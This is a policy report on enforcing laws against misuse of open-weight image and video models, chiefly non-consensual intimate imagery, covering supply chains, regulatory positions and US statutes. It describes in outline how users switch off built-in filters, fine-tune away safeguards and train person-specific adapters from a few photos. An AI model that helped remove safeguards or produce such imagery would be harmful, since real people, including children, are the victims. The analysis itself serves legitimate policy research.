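# Can laws on the use of generative models be enforced once the weights are open?

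## What open weights are and where the law can act on their use

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Developers train it on large collections of examples, which produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output for each request. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers keep it on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or a paid connection, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others release models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the file, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call these models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, distinguishes the two terms because most of these developers withhold their training data and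 code, and some attach restrictive licences.

Many governments now forbid particular uses of generative models. The best-documented misuse is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Where the person is a child, the images are child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Other laws deal with faked recordings of candidates before elections. Such laws are hard to enforce when the weights are open, since the user may be the only person who knows what the model produced. Stability AI published the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how people use open weights and what anyone else can do about it.

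### From a downloaded file to an altered photograph

Most people get an open model from a model host, a service that stores models for download or runs them in the browser. The two most relevant here are Hugging Face and Civitai. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that in early 2025 the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion together had about 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. The user loads the file into a free program with a graphical interface and types a description or supplies a picture. A home computer is enough, but image models of this family need a graphics card with about 8 gigabytes of memory and video models need about 24, which for now limits many people to still images. Once downloaded, the model works without an internet connection or an account.

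The user can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Someone who wants better pictures of livestock, for example, can train the model a little longer on pictures of cows. Fine-tuning the whole model takes a lot of computing power, so most people train an adapter instead. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds small tables of numbers to the model and adjusts only those, leaving the original weights unchanged. The result is a small separate file that others can load alongside the same base model. Hawkins and colleagues found that an adapter for drawing one particular person could be made with as few as 20 photographs and a 24-gigabyte graphics card in about 15 minutes.

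Researchers counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The variants had been downloaded close to 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. Nobody knows how many images people have made with these models, because one download can yield none or thousands.

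By 2026, tools needed only one photograph of a person instead of 20. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. Of the 24,105 AI-made items it identifies, 55.8% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of that increase comes from where the studies looked. The earlier ones covered public model hosts and a marketplace that allowed only celebrities, whereas this board takes requests about anyone. Still, almost everybody has a photograph online, and Stable Diffusion and other open models produced most of the items whose origin the researchers could trace.

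### What a developer gives up on release

Two image models from 2022 show the difference between closed and open weights. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and kept the weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI required users to register with an email address, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, checked the finished images, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating these safeguards behind the scenes. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit images. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and Stability AI had no way of knowing who was breaking the agreement. Researchers got some explicit pictures past OpenAI's safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of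 particular people, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making them.

A company that releases its model's weights loses more than its filters. While it hosts the model, it can limit how many requests a customer makes, investigate a complaint, or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that it loses these powers over every copy that leaves its servers. Recall is perhaps the clearest case. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's own open model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version of that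 model, but it could not make anyone install it.

A model host can delete its copy, which deters casual users but does less against a community that expects deletions. Cui and colleagues studied sexually explicit model files that 4chan users shared with one another. They found that hosts had deleted 63% of the files from their original location at least once, and that all of the deleted files were still available through other links.

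Open weights also weaken labelling. A hosted service can add a hidden mark or a record of origin to every image, but a person running the model at home can leave the label out or remove it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts that open release "fundamentally undermines" reliable labelling and that developers cannot trace misuse to its source. This admission is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models itself.

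Keeping the weights private does not by itself prevent abuse. In late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had it produce thousands of sexualised images of women and children an hour. The abuse did not depend on open weights, and xAI had controls that it had not used well. But because a company ran Grok and distributed its app through the App Store, Apple could threaten to remove it. That threat does not work against someone running a downloaded model on their own computer. Open weights also have valuable uses. A clinic can run a model without sending patient records to an outside firm, speakers of small languages can adapt one, and independent researchers can study how it works internally.

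### Who handles the model between developer and victim

Several other people and firms may be involved between the developer and the finished image. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers put models on hosts, modifiers download and alter them and upload the results, which other modifiers alter again, and app operators build services on the models that work best. An individual with some skill can skip the apps and download a model directly. Here, a distributor is anyone who offers a modified model, or an app built on one, to other people. A user is someone who only runs a model and receives its output, and a platform is a service on which people share the finished images.

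| Link in the chain | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data and tests before release; public download counts afterwards | The release itself, and what goes into training |
| Modifier | The photographs behind an adapter, and so whom it depicts | Its own uploads |
| Model host | Files, titles, tags, descriptions and uploaders' accounts; requests too, if it runs models in the browser | Listings and accounts on its own service |
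| App operator | The uploaded photograph, the result, and any account or payment | Any request and any customer |
| User | Everything | The act |
| Platform | The post, the account behind it and complaints about it | The post, the account and often further copies |

Hosts can see a good deal about the variants they distribute. Hawkins and colleagues had no inside access to Civitai, but they found most of their 35,000 variants because uploaders had filed them under the site's own "Celebrity" tag, often with the person's name as the title. The developer has great influence when it releases the weights but almost none afterwards. Casper and colleagues also point out that models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is legally accountable for a harm.

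Plenty of businesses outside this chain also make the abuse easier. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew on more than a hundred sources, from court filings to investigative journalism, to map 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made NCII. They sort them by the part each plays:

- Creation: training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces through which people use them. The interfaces include nudify apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.
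- Distribution: the channels where the images circulate, from social media to dedicated sites.
- Discovery: communities that teach people how to make deepfakes, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructure: developer platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and "critical service providers", which supply web hosting, domain names and sign-in.
- Monetisation: payment processors.

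The last two groups include some very large firms. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided sign-in for 53. The map shows the roles that the sources document, but not how much each contributes. It also can't show what share of commercial nudify apps depend on open models, which is unknown because the sites seldom disclose which model they run and Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had traced it.

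### One photograph by two routes

Suppose a student copies a classmate's picture from social media and wants a fake nude of her.

The student first uses a nudify site. He signs in with an existing Google account, uploads the picture, pays (prices start at about six cents an image) and downloads the result. Google now has a record of the sign-in, the payment firm has a record of the charge, and the site's hosting company knows who rents the server, or at least who pays for it. The site's operator has had both the original photograph and the fake on its machines, but may not have kept them. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave for investigators, lists stored inputs and outputs, log files and billing records among the things that may survive on a provider's server. According to the guide, billing and usage records may be the only evidence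 left when investigators can't access the model itself. The student's own device will probably hold the downloaded image and some browser traces.

Then he does the same at home. He downloads an open image model and a version that someone has fine-tuned for undressing people, and runs both offline on the same photograph. The model host may have a log of the download, but thousands of others fetched the same file, and the log does not show what he did with it. No operator, payment firm or sign-in service has any record of the act. All the evidence of it is on his computer, and that evidence can be very good. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, put ten test prompts through each of three programs for running models locally and then examined the disks. LM Studio had kept every prompt and answer with timestamps. Ollama had kept the prompts typed at its command line but not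 the answers. llama.cpp left no prompts on the disk when the user typed them in an interactive session. Murtuza tested language models, so the result carries over to image programs only by analogy, and he assumed an examiner who already had the machine and an owner who had not encrypted it or shredded files. Some image programs also write the generation settings into the picture file.

Finally, the student posts both pictures in a group chat. The chat service has a record of which account posted them and when, and the other members have the pictures on their phones and can show them to a teacher or the police. If the service encrypts messages end to end, it cannot see the pictures unless a member reports them. Establishing that he sent them does not require knowing how he made either one. According to Staeves and colleagues, investigators can use established techniques to reconstruct what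 a user did, and often what he intended, but need new techniques to tell whether a picture is AI-generated.

Police can still trace the student if he uses his home computer, but their inquiry has fewer places to start. If he uses the nudify site, police who obtain the operator's records could find him, and perhaps his other victims, before anyone complains. If he makes the picture at home, they must first suspect him and have a legal basis to seize his computer, and the suspicion will normally come from the chat. No one else would have any sign that the home-made picture existed if he had never shared it.

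### Two kinds of law and three tests

A use law forbids a harmful act done with a model, such as publishing a fake nude of a real person. A supply duty falls on those who make, host or offer a model or a tool built on it. In the example, a use law can apply to the student on either route. A supply duty can apply to the nudify site on the first route. The second route involves no site, so a supply duty can apply only to the developer, the person who fine-tuned the model or the host. Takedown regimes, which require a platform to remove an image after a valid notice, apply only once copies are circulating.

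American legislatures have overwhelmingly chosen to regulate use. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes, enacted in 44 states by May 2026, and found that only five explicitly addressed technology firms. Two of the five, in California and New York, deal with removing posted images. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 likewise makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them.

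Some states also regulate the software or its developers, and the wording of each law determines who is covered. Tennessee makes it an offence to produce, distribute or possess software *designed* to create the prohibited material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of image technology that someone *used* to create it, if reasonable safeguards were missing. A nudify app with no customers yet might therefore break the law in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. The reverse is probably true of a general-purpose open model, which its developer designed for all kinds of pictures and other people used to create the prohibited material. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) had already objected that governance proposals tend to assume a trustworthy tool misused by a bad user, when many of these tools exist only to undress people. Minnesota's law of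 May 2026 targets such tools by forbidding whoever controls a website, app or other service to let users nudify an image with it. By Ding and colleagues' reading, it does not cover the underlying models.

Whether any such law is enforced is a separate question from whether it applies, and it needs a definition. Three tests serve here.

The first test is whether offenders can be identified, meaning that someone can connect an image or an app to a particular person or company with evidence a court would accept. The second is whether they are sanctioned. A statute fails this test if nobody has been convicted, fined or successfully sued under it, or if it catches only a handful of people among many thousands. Both tests apply to supply duties as much as to use laws, but under supply duties the offender is a business, which may have a false address or be based in a country that will not cooperate.

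The third test is whether harm falls, meaning that fewer people are depicted or fewer viewers see the results. Individual sanctions can succeed without reducing harm, because misuse moves to another tool, host or country when one closes. This is called displacement. In an early example, Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, which grew into the largest site of its kind. Displacement is hard to measure, especially when the victims are private individuals. Cui and colleagues saw images of one celebrity in 38 different threads, whereas images of people who were not famous rarely left the thread where they first appeared. A fall in complaints could mean that people are making fewer images, or that the people in them have not found out.

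## Three positions on where the law should act

Almost everyone agrees that a person who publishes a fake nude of a classmate should answer for it, but they disagree about who else should. Supporters of the user-liability position would punish only harmful acts and leave models alone. Supporters of the intermediary position would also put duties on the hosts, apps, app stores, payment firms and platforms between the developer and the victim. Supporters of the developer-duty position want rules that bind developers before anyone can download the weights.

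People can lean towards more than one of these positions. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI co-wrote the paper that gave the user-liability side its main analytical tool, and she is also one of Kamachee and colleagues, who argue for safeguards before release. Michelle Ding is another of Kamachee's colleagues, and the map of the technologies behind NCII that she published with a different group (Ding and colleagues) is the fullest statement of the intermediary case. Much of the disagreement is about predictions, such as how many offenders police can find or whether a safeguard lasts once strangers have the file.

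### Punish the act and leave the model alone

Supporters of user liability argue that the harm comes from how a model is used. A model that can draw a naked body hurts nobody until someone uses it to depict a real person without consent, and other people download the same file for harmless reasons. People made fake nudes with Photoshop for years, and legislators did not respond by restricting Photoshop. A 2025 Texas law takes roughly this approach. According to Ding and colleagues, it makes it an offence for an individual to create an intimate deepfake without consent, and it contains an exemption for providers or developers of publicly accessible AI software.

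Civil-liberties critics add that a ban on tools also covers a great deal of lawful expression. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, makes this case against Minnesota's ban on nudify services, which xAI has challenged in court. He thinks people should shun those who use the apps, but he objects to how the ban is drafted. Under the First Amendment, a state that restricts protected speech because of its content must usually choose the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. An older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images met that standard in 2020, largely because it covered only intentional sharing without the subject's consent. A court can examine intent and consent when it tries one person for one image, but a ban on software applies before any image exists.

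Restrictions on models would also burden people who do no harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, describe these burdens for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model after the company retires it, and the company's filters block some research outright, such as simulations of human behaviour that need to include toxic remarks. Few newcomers can afford to train a large model, since the computing for Llama 2, Meta's open language model of 2023, would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. If a handful of companies run all the models, they alone decide what a model may write or draw. Brookings adds that machines such as rescue drones cannot wait for a remote server to answer.

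Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the economic benefits are largely undocumented, that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing, and that some research needs the training data, which releasing the weights does not provide.

### The idea of marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution was a way of asking how dangerous an open model is. They argued that the question should be about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models, older software or a web search. A language model that explains a dangerous virus adds little if an encyclopedia explains it just as well. They set out six steps for measuring this and worked through them for two kinds of misuse. For NCII the steps run as follows:

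1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures.
2. Establish the risk without open foundation models. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. Establish the existing defences. Platforms can limit the spread of images, and the non-profit StopNCII coordinates the removal of known ones.
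4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Modifiers can fine-tune an open model to depict one person, after which people without any skill can use it. Developers of closed models can enforce limits, whereas users of open ones can get around them.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself. Many of the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on models tailored for NCII is, in the paper's words, "feasible and warranted", and so is acting against the images.
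6. State what remains uncertain. Safeguards on future models will not affect models already released, and abusers may move to small or encrypted platforms.

They concluded that open models added considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and that good defences seemed hard to find. They judged the added risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully in this way, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix the flaws first.

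This result weakens marginal risk as a general defence of open weights, because the people who devised the test applied it to the misuse with the longest record and open models failed. The cybersecurity judgement is also out of date. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. The estimate doesn't directly show whether attackers or defenders gain more from open models, but it means we can no longer assume these models are too weak to matter.

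Still, Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, from scam emails to biological weapons, and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they had not shown that open weights increased it.

The choice of baseline also matters. Developers who compare a new model with the open models already on the internet will usually find that it adds little risk. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. Stable Diffusion was a large step beyond Photoshop in 2022, but an image model released today with the same lack of care would be a small step beyond Stable Diffusion and would pass the test on a narrow reading.

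### From the NTIA report to the open letter of 2026

The US government took up the same reasoning in 2024. In its report on powerful open-weight models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, considered three options: restrict the weights, monitor risks and keep the ability to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends the second. It says the government should not restrict the weights "at this time", but should collect and evaluate evidence, act on it, and keep open the option of restricting certain classes of model later. The approach had support outside industry too. The Open Technology Institute at New America, a think tank, welcomed it in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

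NTIA did not claim to have shown that open weights were safe. The law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the agency's method as a marginal risk analysis. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA said that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even with perfect forecasts of what models could do. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous capability had been released. The government could still act, after a delay, on a closed model, but it would have no means of recalling one whose weights were open.

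Later US policy has leaned further towards openness. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 called for developers to make open models freely available to anyone in the world, The Jerusalem Post reported. In June 2026 he ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release, with voluntary government reviews. The version that officials completed in August leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials told AI companies that same week that they might add them.

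In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, companies set out their position in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it. The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights, but they oppose prohibition. They argue that companies that depend on one closed model risk being locked in to its provider, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argue that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need models of similar strength. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" instead of an assumption that closed systems are safer.

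The letter does not mention NCII, which is a demonstrated harm. Amazon, Cloudflare, GitHub, Google and Hugging Face all signed the letter, and all appear on Ding and colleagues' map of firms whose services help people make or find NCII. That does not make their arguments wrong, but it does mean that several of the firms defending open weights would have new duties under the intermediary position too.

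### Act on the firms in between

Many people run models at home, and they are hard to find. The commercial trade in fake nudes depends on far fewer parties. The established companies that supply nudify sites with servers, sign-in and payment have legal addresses and other business to protect. Ding and colleagues conclude that laws that only criminalise individuals are "simply not enough" to prevent abuse at scale. They compare the present approach to whack-a-mole, because when one app disappears, another takes its place. They want legislators to look at everything the apps have in common.

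State attorneys general have made the same argument. In August 2025, 47 of them wrote to search and payment companies, according to *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), published by their national association (NAAG). They asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer people away from the tools, because a search for "undress apps" led straight to them without any warning. They asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay to refuse service to known sellers of NCII and to look for others themselves.

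Writing to nine services is much easier than tracing thousands of users, but the letters were only requests. *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the firms as ones that "indirectly facilitate" the images and says the letters are meant to open lines of communication. The firms' indirect role makes legal action harder, because a company that processes a payment has not made or published anything. In the United States, Section 230, a statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post, probably also makes it harder to sue a search engine or a host.

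Supporters of the intermediary position therefore try to show that these firms are more than bystanders. One argument is that Apple and Google take a share of what nudify apps earn in their stores. Another is that some firms actively help. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation of Hugging Face, concludes that the site not only stores tools that make NCII but also helps people compare and improve them. The evidence comes largely from Spaces, a Hugging Face feature that lets visitors run a model in the browser. Hugging Face's own service then handles the request, which is much more than storing a file. AI Forensics draws no legal conclusions from its findings.

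Two days after that report appeared, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The company had reportedly said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked whether it had tried and what had stopped it. She also asked whether the host, the operator of a given Space, or the developer of the underlying model is responsible for preventing misuse. A law on intermediaries would have to settle that question, since each of the three can claim that the others are responsible.

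The usual objection is that determined abusers will find another route, but supporters reply that most abusers are not very determined. Kamachee and colleagues point out that many people who make NCII are teenagers, and they compare the problem with online piracy. Anyone willing to search can still find a pirated film, yet one review found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14% when search engines stopped linking to pirate copies. The analogy is loose, because someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy a legal copy, and there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. But it shows that a measure can work without stopping everybody. If the student from the earlier example finds no nudify site on the first page of results, he may well not bother to install an image model.

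This position is also more precise. A host can delete an adapter trained to draw one actress and leave the base model available. Kapoor and colleagues endorse this kind of crackdown, and its precision lets someone oppose restrictions on general models while still wanting the law to act against Civitai or a nudify site. Masnick objects to the breadth of the Minnesota ban, so a narrower law on purpose-built tools might answer some of his objection.

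Nobody has measured well where the abuse goes next. When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Ding and colleagues list the "ripple effects" of interventions as a subject for future research, so their map shows where to intervene but not what each intervention would achieve. Payment firms are a further problem, because a card company worried about its reputation has little reason to separate abuse from lawful adult material, and a seller it drops in error has no court to appeal to. Kamachee and colleagues, who want platforms to do much more, accept that explicit AI images can have consensual and ethical uses.

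When someone makes an image at home with a model he already has, and never shares the image, no intermediary is involved. Only the developer could have affected what that copy can do.

### Put duties on developers before release

The argument for placing duties on developers is that their choices before release are the only ones that affect every copy at once. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once the weights are open, and later measures deal with copies one at a time.

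Tse and colleagues explain why the skill needed to remove a safeguard offers little protection. They distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse a model, from ordinary users who change nothing to organisations with resources like the developer's own. A closed service can exclude some of these people, but open weights are available to all of them. An ordinary user does not need to know how to remove a safeguard, because one professional team can do it and publish the result. The developer should therefore judge the model by the worst that a capable group could turn it into, rather than by its behaviour at release. For the same reason, extra precautions should begin at a lower level of capability for an open model than for a closed one.

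There are also few developers. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular families of open video models and found that one, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for about 62% of the search results for explicit model variants on Civitai and a site that archives it. If most of the abuse comes from a few models, changes by their developers could matter a great deal.

Kamachee and colleagues propose four kinds of work before release:

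- Filter the training data. A model that has seen no pornography has to learn from scratch what explicit images look like, so the abuser must supply the examples and the computing. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and people who wanted explicit images largely ignored that version.
- Alter the trained model so that it loses the capability and resists relearning it. Current methods are fragile, and a modest amount of further training can undo many of them.
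- Test the model as an abuser would use it. An evaluator who only types requests learns how the original behaves. One who first fine-tunes it on harmful examples learns what people will be able to do with it a week later.
- Release in stages. The developer can begin with access through its own servers, then let customers fine-tune the model there, then publish part of the weights, and watch for abuse at each stage before publishing the rest.

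None of the ten developers reported testing its model after harmful fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues argue that this will not correct itself, because a company that describes its safeguards gives critics something to examine, while one that says nothing attracts less attention. A legal duty to report would remove the advantage of staying silent. They do not ask for a ban on powerful open models, and they acknowledge that staged release in particular is harder for academics and small firms than for large companies.

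Supporters of this position argue that early releases shape later ones, so it is not too late to act. The image collection LAION-5B appeared in March 2022. Researchers found CSAM in it in December 2023, and its makers published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original to train models that people still use. On this view, each careless release makes the next few years worse, even if it is not the first.

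### How far the duty should go

Some writers would go beyond safeguards and keep certain weights private. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some highly capable models expected in the near future might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. The framework by Tse and colleagues also allows for withholding weights. It sorts models into a green zone, where the developer may publish the weights, a yellow zone, where release is restricted or staged, and a red zone, where the developer suspends release. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, first gave its model GLM-5.3 to selected security firms, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. The framework is voluntary, and the developer decides which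 zone its model is in.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a middle position. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would base the next steps on the results. He doubts the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics have accused it of trying to protect that business, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which weakens the accusation somewhat.

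Kapoor and colleagues object that an open developer cannot be responsible for what happens downstream because it can neither monitor nor prevent it. They call such obligations "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" to meet. This argument is strong against a law that holds the developer liable for every abusive image, but much weaker against one that requires the developer to filter its data or test its model, because the developer fully controls those tasks. The Arkansas law falls between the two, because a suit requires both an abusive image and a lack of reasonable safeguards. The outcome would depend largely on whether a court considers a safeguard reasonable when users can remove it.

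Requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would raise a constitutional question in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections in case they do.

Geography may be the hardest problem. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin points out, and so is Wan 2.x, the video model that Kamachee and colleagues found at the centre of explicit use. An American duty on developers would not cover Wan's developer, whose conduct best illustrates the need for one. Hedlin wants the United States to build safer open models so that people have an alternative. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still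 help, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Amodei says testing has to be global, and include China, to work. He thinks this may be possible because the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. He also thinks a ban on American companies using Chinese models would achieve little, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

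Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with keeping AI secure and controllable, both of which Xi Jinping called for in July 2026. Other states could partly get around the problem by requiring hosts to list only models whose developers have met certain conditions, since people outside China get Alibaba's models largely through Hugging Face and Civitai, both American companies. That would turn the developer-duty position into a version of the intermediary one, and it would have the same weakness, because people could still download the model from a host elsewhere.

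### Accept the spread and build defences

Some people accept most of these premises but conclude, as a fourth position, that governments should focus on making people and institutions harder to harm. If users are hidden, services replaceable and many developers out of reach, they argue, governments should assume that capable models will be everywhere. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on Amodei's proposals, still wants regulation of dangerous capabilities but thinks institutions should also become resilient enough to cope when almost anyone can get powerful AI. The industry letter's request that defenders have access to models as strong as the attackers' relies on a similar idea.

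Tse and colleagues include this in their framework as societal resilience. The danger a release creates depends on the settings in which people will run the model, the range of people who might misuse it, and what they could make it do, while resilience determines how much of that danger a society can absorb. The same model could be acceptable to publish in a country whose DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences and unacceptable in one whose suppliers do not. Openness can add to resilience by letting defenders build their own tools, but only if they do so faster than attackers gain from the same release.

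The idea works best where a defence can stop the attack. Once a company repairs a flaw in its software, an intruder can no longer use a model to exploit it. The equivalent for a fake nude is less clear. A school can respond quickly and take the victim's side, and friends can learn not to believe or share such pictures, but the image humiliates people even when everybody knows it is fake. The nearest thing to a technical defence is stopping copies from circulating, which again depends on platforms and takedown duties. For NCII, then, accepting the spread seems less an alternative to the three positions than a reason to work on the later links in the chain.

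### What each position predicts

The positions lead to different predictions about the same evidence. Not all of their supporters state these predictions outright, so the table lists what must be true for each position to work as a guide to lawmaking. Some predictions are compatible. For example, police could convict many offenders while hosts also reduced the supply of tools. Other findings would directly weaken one position. If safeguards disappear after an hour of fine-tuning, the developer-duty position loses most of its case for anything short of withholding the weights.

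| Point in dispute | User-liability position | Intermediary position | Developer-duty position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and punishing people who misuse open models | Shared images, witnesses and seized devices lead police to enough offenders to deter others | Convictions stay rare beside the number of users, and many depend on records that an app or platform kept | Convictions come after the harm and leave the supply of tools as it was |
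| Removing images on request | Removal helps the victim, but punishing the person who posted the image does more to prevent the next one | Removal limits harm if platforms act fast and also look for copies | Removal falls behind, because anyone with the model can make a new image |
| Stopping nudify apps and model hosts | Customers move to another service, so closures matter less than prosecutions | Use falls when apps lose hosting, payment and store listings, and much of it does not return | New apps appear as long as capable open models are available to build them on |
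| Holding developers responsible, and the life of their safeguards | Users remove the safeguards, and courts cannot fairly blame a developer for acts it could not see | Safeguards help a little, but hosts that distribute modified versions matter more | Filtered training data and similar measures survive long enough to put off most abusers |
| Free-speech challenges | Narrow laws against harmful acts stand, while bans on tools and broad categories of content fall | Duties stand if they cover only services built for abuse or firms that have received notice | Duties to test and filter stand as product rules, while a licence to publish weights is more vulnerable |
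| More capable open models | Existing criminal law suffices unless someone shows a marginal risk for the particular danger | The approach carries over where a crime needs a supplier, a host or a payment, and fails where it does not | The case becomes stronger, because nobody can recall the weights and a single misuse could do enormous harm |

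## Can people who misuse open models be identified and punished?

Courts can punish the user of an open model only if police learn who he is and the law forbids what he did. Until 2025, federal prosecutors in the United States had no offence specific to fake nudes of adults and relied on broader ones such as cyberstalking. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* created one, which took effect when President Trump signed the bill on 19 May 2025. The Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

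### What the Take It Down Act forbids

The Act makes it a crime to use an online service to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or what the Act calls digital forgeries. For a forgery that shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the defendant knowingly published it;
- the person depicted did not consent to publication (consent to making the image is not enough);
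- the image does not show something the person had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and is not a matter of public concern;
- the defendant meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause it, which includes psychological, financial and reputational harm.

If the forgery shows a minor, consent does not matter. Prosecutors must instead prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The Act leaves child pornography to older statutes with much longer sentences, so this offence is probably most useful for nude images of children that don't meet those statutes' definition of child pornography.

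| Offence | Maximum if the victim is an adult | Maximum if the victim is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A court must also order anyone convicted of publishing to pay restitution and to forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used for the crime, such as a computer.

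Prosecutors do not have to prove which program made the image, because the definition of a forgery covers any technological means. This matters for open models. Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat said in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that it is extremely difficult to know which tool someone used without access to their device or browser history.

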